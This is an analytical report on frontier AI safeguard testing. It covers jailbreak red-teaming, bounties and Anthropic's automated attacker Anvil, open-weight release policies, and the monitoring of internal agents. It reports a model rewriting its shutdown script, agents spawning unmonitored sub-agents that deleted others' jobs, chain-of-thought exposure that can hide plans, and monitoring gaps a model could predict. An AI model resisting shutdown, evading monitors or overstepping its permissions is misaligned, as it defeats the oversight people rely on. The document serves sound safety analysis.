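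In-house testers have the best access, but they also have the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic has a second internal team that checks the work of the people who build and test its safeguards. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a speaker from that team describes it as a "second line of defense" that reviews the company's safeguards reports for flaws. The second team can catch mistakes that the first overlooked, but the conflict of interest remains because both teams answer to the same company.

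The Frontier Model Forum says developers test safeguards both individually and together. Testing a classifier on its own makes it easier to locate a fault, while testing the whole system can reveal faults that appear only when parts that work on their own are combined.

### What the 2025 tests found

Before the public challenge, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Participants in the public challenge then found at least one universal jailbreak against a later version, so the first result poorly predicted what a larger group could do.

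Neither exercise tested the classifiers that Anthropic put into service in May 2025. These classifiers were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms, which could have made them easier to defeat. Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the version it planned to release. It applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The new version also blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the version that had withstood the first exercise.

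These results are good evidence that the new classifiers handled old attacks well, but human red-teamers still found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information from the new version. Most of the answers were much worse than an unprotected model's, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the weaknesses.

### What the 2026 tests found

In January 2026, Anthropic announced that people had spent 1,700 hours attacking its next generation of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026). Taken alone, this result suggests that the safeguards were getting ahead of the attackers.

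UK AISI built a fully automated system that produces universal jailbreaks, and it succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Those classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, with only one fully successful attack. The only feedback the system received was whether each input was blocked. It also defeated a classifier that OpenAI uses to screen requests, and UK AISI believes it was the first automated attack to defeat either company's classifiers.

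Other outside researchers have tested a wider range of harms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts, covering 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. They counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Unlike a test of eight questions about one kind of weapon, such a study can show which kinds of harm a model handles worst, though it can't explore each aim as deeply as a person who spends 50 hours on a few questions.

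### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives January 2027 as the target date and says the company was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic wanted the method partly because future attackers might include state-sponsored teams, which a bounty can't imitate. On 19 October, it announced that it had met the goal on 6 October.

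Anthropic compared an automated system's results with the best human submissions on eight challenges from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. Each challenge was paired with three generations of deployed Anthropic biology classifiers, giving 24 combinations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system did better in 23 and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had been open for weeks or months.

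Anthropic published a fuller account in November, in which it named the system Anvil. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that in one biology bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's three candidate universal jailbreaks were more severe than the two best human ones, both on average and in the worst case.

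The comparison can't show that Anvil is better than the best human attackers. Bounty participants choose how much time to spend, and a state could employ a large team of experts for a year. Anvil also has tools for probing classifier scores, which an ordinary attacker can't see. If it used them here, part of its lead came from access to those scores.

Nor does it show that people are no longer needed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 kinds of strategy:

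| Who used the strategy | Number of kinds | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| Only people | 18 | Median score of 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | Median score of 0.65 |

People's own strategies were less effective on average, but they made up a third of the total. A developer that replaced its bounty with Anvil might never test its safeguards against them. Safeguards also have to withstand the best of those 18 strategies, and a median gives little information about how effective the best ones were.

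The safeguards did worse against Anvil in cybersecurity. Anthropic asked outside experts to attack four protected versions of its models on six tasks, again giving 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success on 11. Anthropic did not count nine of those because the experts had relied on other, less protected models for part of the work. Anvil succeeded on all 24, and its first success took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

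The safeguards did make attacks take more effort. On the cyber tests, Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages with the protections on. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without them and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. A program may need only a few more hours to send the extra messages. But monitoring can much more easily detect an account that sends thousands of suspicious messages, so the extra messages could matter more than the extra time.

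An outsider could not easily copy Anvil using Claude. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, those safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first message. An attacker would need another strong model without such safeguards. That is an obstacle only while such models are scarce, and Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable model.

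### Why hours without a jailbreak don't prove safety

A result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" reports how much testing was done, but it doesn't rule out people finding many jailbreaks after release. A rough calculation can assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If they find none in 1,700 hours, the 3/n rule for events not yet observed gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/1,700 per hour, or about one every 570 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent 50 hours trying after release, a total of 50,000 hours, they would find about 88 at that upper limit.

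The real number could be zero, and many of the discoveries would probably be the same jailbreak, but the test can't distinguish between these cases. The calculation also assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers, although attackers can learn from one another and use newer models.

Hours of testing are even less informative when attacks are automated. In another of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. Human experts needed about 102,200 requests to achieve their first substantial success, while Anvil, an automated attacker, needed 435.

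Two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anvil's cyber successes don't contradict this result, because they were on individual tasks. But the result can still give false comfort, since an attacker who can get past the safeguards on each task separately in a few hours has little need of a universal jailbreak.

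If skilled testers try hard for thousands of hours and fail to find a universal jailbreak, a casual user will probably fail too. Before developers used classifiers as safeguards, anyone could find a working universal jailbreak for most models with an internet search. A developer that reports the hours spent testing should also report who the testers were, what access and tools they had, and how close they came to succeeding.

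### From test results to a release decision

Anthropic's May 2025 report shows how a developer can use such results to argue for release. Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way, and it did not set a numerical threshold.

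Anthropic then argued that a novice making a weapon would need help for weeks or months, and to get that help would probably need a universal jailbreak that was already public. Red-teaming showed that such jailbreaks were hard to find, and when one appeared, Anthropic expected to notice it through its bounty, its monitoring and its searches of online forums. It could then often repair the weakness within one to ten days. Anthropic concluded that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

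That estimate depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long they last:

share of time exposed ≈ new jailbreaks per day × days until repair

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and works for five days before the developer fixes it, attackers can use one about a sixth of the time. Cutting the repair time to two days reduces that share to one fifteenth. Reducing new jailbreaks to one every 75 days, with repairs still taking five days, would have the same effect. A developer can therefore justify release with imperfect classifiers if it finds and fixes their faults quickly.

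But this works only for jailbreaks the developer knows about. Someone who finds one and keeps it private could use it for months. Anthropic considered this unlikely because many other people were searching for the same weaknesses and would probably report them. That assumption was reasonable when jailbreaks took skilled people 50 hours, but it is weaker if an attacker has a program that produces new ones in a day or two.

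The argument also depends on the attack being slow. Anthropic acknowledged that it had less assurance against threats where a little help would be enough. A repair that takes several days may interrupt a weapons project, but it will usually come too late to stop a cyberattack that takes hours. The same test result can therefore support release for one kind of risk but not another.

OpenAI faced this problem with cyber risks after finding that Astra met its Critical threshold. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk is no more precise than Anthropic's old standard, so people at both companies have to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

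### Faults in the tests themselves

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When Anthropic says a model is safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The guidance adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

A developer that reports only how its safeguards perform against a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate its progress, as Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning shows. As the company improved its classifiers, the share of attacks they missed in a fixed set fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, nearly an 80-fold improvement. But when Anvil could change its attacks in response, it needed only about three times as many requests as before to succeed in half its sessions. The fixed test is still useful for quickly checking that an old weakness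 hasn't returned.

Anthropic also compared both results with real traffic. Successful attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. The company made other improvements over the same period, so it does not credit the whole drop to its work with Anvil. Still, checking a test against real use is the best available way to find out whether its scores are meaningful.

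Another fault is testing with the wrong questions. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions related to dangerous biology and 72.3% of another, but 100% of those from its own trial on planning an attack. The public sets exclude the most hazardous material by design, so a classifier could reasonably let many of their questions through. A developer that tried to reach 100% on them would mostly block legitimate science.

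The definition of success can also distort results. Anthropic reasonably excluded the nine cyberattacks that relied on other models, because it wanted to know whether its own safeguards had failed, but a real attacker can use other models. A developer could report the count without such attacks to show how well its safeguards worked, and the count with them to show how much an attacker could achieve.

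Finally, a test result applies only where the safeguard is running. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its classifiers failed and let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and it expected such periods to be rare. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the gap in coverage of contractors' chats had lasted 11 months. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this gap, so developers also need to check regularly that each safeguard is switched on for everyone it should cover.

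## What changes when a model's weights will be published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't apply its classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The developer also can't check that any safeguard is switched on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to improve safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model.

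Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't fix copies it doesn't control, so any weakness lasts as long as those copies do. Anthropic's 2025 argument, that a developer can release a model behind imperfect classifiers if it finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly, therefore doesn't apply. Nearly all the protection has to come from testing the model before release and deciding whether to release it.

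### What the test has to assume

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can remove it with further training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. A good score on a jailbreak test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

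Testers have to estimate the most dangerous model that a skilled user could make from the published one. That user might remove the refusals, train the model in new abilities or connect it to better tools. One skilled person is enough, because they can share the altered model with thousands of others. People will also keep improving the software around a published model for years, while its developer can test it only with today's tools. A cautious developer would therefore want the model to be well below the dangerous level.

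OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an early test of this kind on gpt-oss, a model the company released in August 2025. OpenAI trained the model further to make it as dangerous as possible, a method it calls *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag exercises.

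The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold for biology. But the gap was small on some tests. Zhang reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss, so attackers already had alternatives.

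The availability of similar models is a reasonable argument for a single release, but it can mislead when applied to a series of releases. Suppose six developers, one after another, each publish a model 5% more capable than the best one already available. Each adds little, but the last model is 34% more capable than the best one available at the start (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

### What open-weight developers did in 2026

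DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It gives a model a separate rating in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for each tier:

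| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

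For every model it may publish, DeepSeek also runs tests without the guardrails used on its servers. It paid Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, to assess one of its open-weight models. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the fee didn't depend on the results. ChinaTechNews reports that in this assessment the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% with them. The test concerned misalignment, not misuse, but anyone who downloads the model gets it without the guardrails.

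The weak point of DeepSeek's system is that its tiers depend on what other companies have released. If a careless rival publishes a very capable model, DeepSeek's next model could fall into L1 without being any safer. As closed models improve, a model that would have been L3 in the spring could be L2 by the autumn. The red lines matter more because they don't have to change when competitors release new models. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee draws its seven or more members from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary.

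Other developers released their models in stages. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. The British and American government institutes tested the model together between those dates, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot then had four days to act before publishing. Stronger refusals would have done little lasting good by then, so the useful decision was whether to publish the weights at all.

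Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the American developer of the open-weight model Inkling decides how openly to release a model. The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it, then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports. It is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Separating them would suit open weights, because removing a model's refusals can't unlock an ability it doesn't have. An attacker would have to train the ability back in, which is probably harder.

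### Red lines and yellow lines

DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework's first version to 18 models.

A *red line* marks an unacceptable outcome, and a *yellow line* marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one. The laboratory draws these lines by considering where a model will run, who might pose a threat and what ability would let them cause harm. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be deployed routinely with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

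None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

These results date from July 2025, and the finding on cyberattacks is a poor guide to current models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment in February, covering five risk areas and adding new scenarios. In August, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's own risk monitor and that the monitor's risk scores had risen severalfold.

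The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models because it calls for controlled deployment. Of the 18 models, 13 were already open, so their developers could no longer control who used them. A developer can act on a yellow result only before publishing the weights. For a model that could cause catastrophic harm, it would be safer to treat the yellow line as the limit for publishing weights and the red line as the limit for hosted models.

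### How much time do restrictions on closed models buy?

Restrictions on a closed model delay attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI estimates this delay for cyberattacks by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a leading open one and counting the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it was comparable to a closed model from November 2025. The gap between open and closed models was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

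Kimi K3 came out a month later and was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading closed models. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks, but that closed models are better at sustaining an operation and recovering from setbacks.

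An attacker who can retry cheaply may not need a reliable model. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, compared with one or two for the best closed models. However, one success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. The simulated network had no active defenders, whereas real companies may notice repeated failures.

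If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, so the real delay could be longer. AISI also tested only cyber abilities, and the gap in biology may be different.

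A delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Once an equally capable open model exists, restrictions on a closed model do much less to stop a determined attacker, but they inconvenience legitimate users as much as before. Developers should review these restrictions when strong open models appear.

### Profiling likely attackers

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers that worry them before testing a model, especially if they intend to publish its weights. The description would rate an attacker at one of four or five levels on each of six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Zhang bases most of the levels on existing theories and frameworks, such as a model of how people acquire skills, but bases those for money and time mainly on data from past cases. The money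 levels, for example, run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

The profiles can change how a developer designs a test. Zhang compares a lone graduate researcher, who has expertise and several months but little money, with a criminal group of five, who have more money and AI skill but know less about their targets and want quick results. Although a policy might call both "moderately capable", the researcher would mainly want help with planning, so a realistic test would use participants with similar expertise. The criminals would want the model to fill gaps in their knowledge, so the test should measure how well it does that. A study using only novices could show little uplift and miss the danger from the researcher.

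Zhang found that four of twelve published safety policies described no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks, and that others used terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers. Zhang wants developers to define attacker profiles in advance and report them with their results, and outside auditors to check that the tests match the profiles.

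The proposal would make results easier to compare, but developers would still have to decide which attackers to include. The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4), so a developer could choose convenient ones. Skill with AI is also a less useful attribute for open weights, because an unskilled attacker can download a copy that an expert has already altered. A profile for an open release should probably assume that an expert has modified the model, even when the attacker is a beginner.

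### The case for publishing

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully match. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also requires access to the weights.

Open weights can also increase competition, since customers don't have to depend on a few companies that control access to the best models. But customers may come to depend on others instead. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that widespread use of Chinese open-weight models may change who relies on whom for technology.

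Supporters of open release argue that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. Security teams can run an open model on private systems, without a classifier mistaking their work for an attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fended off an attack in 2026. Supporters can also argue that if someone will publish a similar model within months anyway, holding one back mostly hurts people who follow the rules.

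The argument that published weights help defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Even there, Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against them all, and that early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The argument is much weaker in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. The argument that someone else will publish anyway also has limits, because only a few developers can build the strongest open models, and each one's decision can affect when a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

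Many of the benefits would remain after a delay. A safety researcher can often work with a model that is six months old, and a hospital that wants to keep its records private doesn't need the model that is best at hacking. The delay would do more harm to competition, because businesses choosing between an open model and a closed one will often want the newest.

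## Are models tested and monitored while only the developer uses them?

A developer's own staff usually work with a new model for weeks before anyone else can, and some models are never released. Anthropic reviews a model before opening it to most of its staff and monitors much of what it does afterwards, but the review is short and the monitoring has gaps. One gap let about 50,000 outside contractors use its models for eleven months with no biological-weapons classifiers running. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less about internal use, so it is hard to say whether they do better.

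### The case for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model could, while still inside the company, harm people who have never used it. Testing before sale makes sense for ordinary products such as cars and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users.

Somebody could steal a model's weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if it stops using the model. Employees could misuse the model, and METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. The model could also cause harm on its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company, and this could begin during training.

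METR therefore wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights they already have before building anything more powerful, and monitor internal use. It points out that governments already require strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses their work. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

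Testing a model's capabilities early lets the company learn how strong its security needs to be, and which staff should have access, while it can still act on the results. The test itself would not stop a thief or a dishonest employee. A model that might misbehave on its own also needs alignment tests and monitoring, because capability tests don't measure how a model tends to behave.

### Are staff safer than the public?

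The most obvious reply to METR is that a company's staff are few and vetted. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to use a model for mass harm. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 200 chance of employing one. These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale explains why developers put most of their testing and monitoring effort into public release.

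However, the rate among employees may differ from the rate among the public. Vetting lowers it, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has a reason to apply for a job at a company that has one. The reply also doesn't cover theft by outsiders or a model that misbehaves while honest staff use it.

A second reply is that testing requires access, and everyone with access to an unreleased model could leak it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditors who can see technical information give better assurance but increase the security risk, while in-house auditors reduce that risk but are less independent. METR itself accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. This is a good reason to be careful about outside testers, but a developer's own staff can still run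 the tests, since they already have access.

Early checks also slow research. Frequent audits cause friction for development and safety teams, and a model keeps changing during training, so a developer may have to repeat an early test later. Longer checks cause more delay. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview took a day, and staff then used the model for six weeks before the company announced it. The 90-day wait that annawang suggests as an eventual rule for internal use is more than twice as long as those six weeks.

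### How long and how widely models run internally

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) the same day. So for at least six weeks, staff were using a model that Anthropic then judged too good at hacking for general release.

METR had advised companies to secure their weights before building more powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company started a major effort to harden its defences in early April, more than a month after internal use of Mythos began. By then it had decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running autonomous agents on a scale the older access controls and monitoring couldn't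 handle.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes were substantial, but they would have been more useful before February. Most teams had met the goals of this effort by early summer.

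Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, disclosed another model, "Model 2", which the company uses internally and has no plans to release. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, but not as big a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It scores only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index.

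The difference is larger on CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview may be partly because Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably.

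Anthropic may have good reasons not to release Model 2. thezvi suggests that it could be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help rivals catch up. But most testing happens in preparation for release, a stage that an internal-only model never reaches. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders therefore know less about what Anthropic's most capable model of that summer could do than about the models it was selling.

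Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. Opus 4.8 reviews proposed changes to that code, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the reviewing. A model that behaved badly in internal use would already have access to the company's systems.

### The review before internal use

Anthropic now holds a formal review before it deploys a model internally. For Model 2, it also began with a limited deployment in parts of the company with better controls, which let it learn from real use while reducing the damage a problem could do.

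thezvi is glad that the review exists but unhappy with its size. It is much shorter than the review before a public release, which Anthropic puts down to practical necessity, and it consists mostly of discussion among a few key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier snapshots of the model. thezvi argues that if internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should come before it.

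That argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. A misaligned model could do most of its potential harm to its developer, such as weakening security or sabotaging research, as soon as staff gave it access to their systems. For misuse, the number of potential attackers still grows most at public release, so Anthropic can reasonably save its longest tests of misuse safeguards for that point. However, a short review can't establish whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of capability in biology, because the expert red-teaming Anthropic relies on to assess this takes much longer than a day.

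Using older snapshots matters less when a model improves gradually, because Anthropic can look at the trend and allow for some further progress. With a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's, the last snapshot could be a poor guide to the version that staff receive.

### Monitoring staff and agents

Anthropic monitors internal use mainly offline. One automated monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads the model's reasoning and answers for most internal users. A second, running on Opus 4.8, also reads what the user asked and focuses on a sample of the actions most likely to have serious effects. Anthropic checks smaller samples of other traffic. Another stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

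The monitors look for deception, sabotage, serious violations of what the user wanted, and attempts to weaken security or avoid oversight. These all concern the model's own behavior. METR was also worried about what an employee might ask a model to do, and a model that helped a malicious employee would not be violating the user's wishes.

Some protections act before any harm is done. The most autonomous agents run in sandboxes or with classifiers that can block their actions, and an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

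The filter makes human review possible by cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185. If nearly all flags are false, those 50 records would be scattered among about 9,000 without it. But in two of Anthropic's tests, the filter also discarded most of the real problems.

A monitor that misses most individual incidents can still catch behaviour that happens often. Suppose a monitor reads half of all actions and flags 40% of the harmful ones it reads, and the filter passes half of those to a person. Each harmful action then has a 10% chance of reaching a person (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). A model that does something harmful 20 times has an 88% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% for a model that does it once. Such monitoring is therefore much better against slow sabotage than against a single irreversible act, such as copying the weights out of the company.

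The calculation also assumes that the misses are random. Anthropic admits that its monitoring of agent activity has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. When the company asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these gaps. thezvi wants every kind of traffic to have at least a small random chance of review, so that a model could never be sure that nobody was checking. This would take few resources and remove much of the problem.

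A member of METR's staff also looked for weaknesses and found several new ones, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. This is limited reassurance, because it means the worst known weaknesses were still there.

The monitors depend heavily on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, since a model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good and conceals its real plans. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained several models this way. It estimates that the grading process could see the reasoning in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this exposure made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. More than once, it had earlier thought it had removed almost every source of the exposure, and then found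 others.

Monitoring can fail for ordinary reasons. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and old instructions caused these to run without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out only because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident, and might not have noticed something less disruptive.

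At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal work by its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, including one kind in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

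Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It raised the rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi found those arguments weaker than he had expected and leans towards "medium". Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

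### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

The most serious failure in the August report concerned misuse. Developers pay many people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use this *human feedback* to train and test the models. Anthropic gets these workers through outside vendors.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

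The cause was a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The setting turned off real-time blocking and the logging that offline checks needed to bring suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Anthropic could then find misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts.

This weakens the argument that internal users are few and vetted. Contractors outnumbered the 5,000 employees in the example above by ten to one, and the vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. According to the report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for people with basic technical skills who want to make a known weapon. The company says such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

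Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcript | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All of them |

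Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been for good or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, since very few people want to make such weapons and the review covered all the traffic. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so one person could have asked for a lot of help over many short conversations. The red-teaming transcripts are also the hardest to judge, because the red-teamers' job was to ask for dangerous things. If the 30 that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, then by the 3/n rule up to about 10% of the others, or some 35 transcripts, could be concerning.

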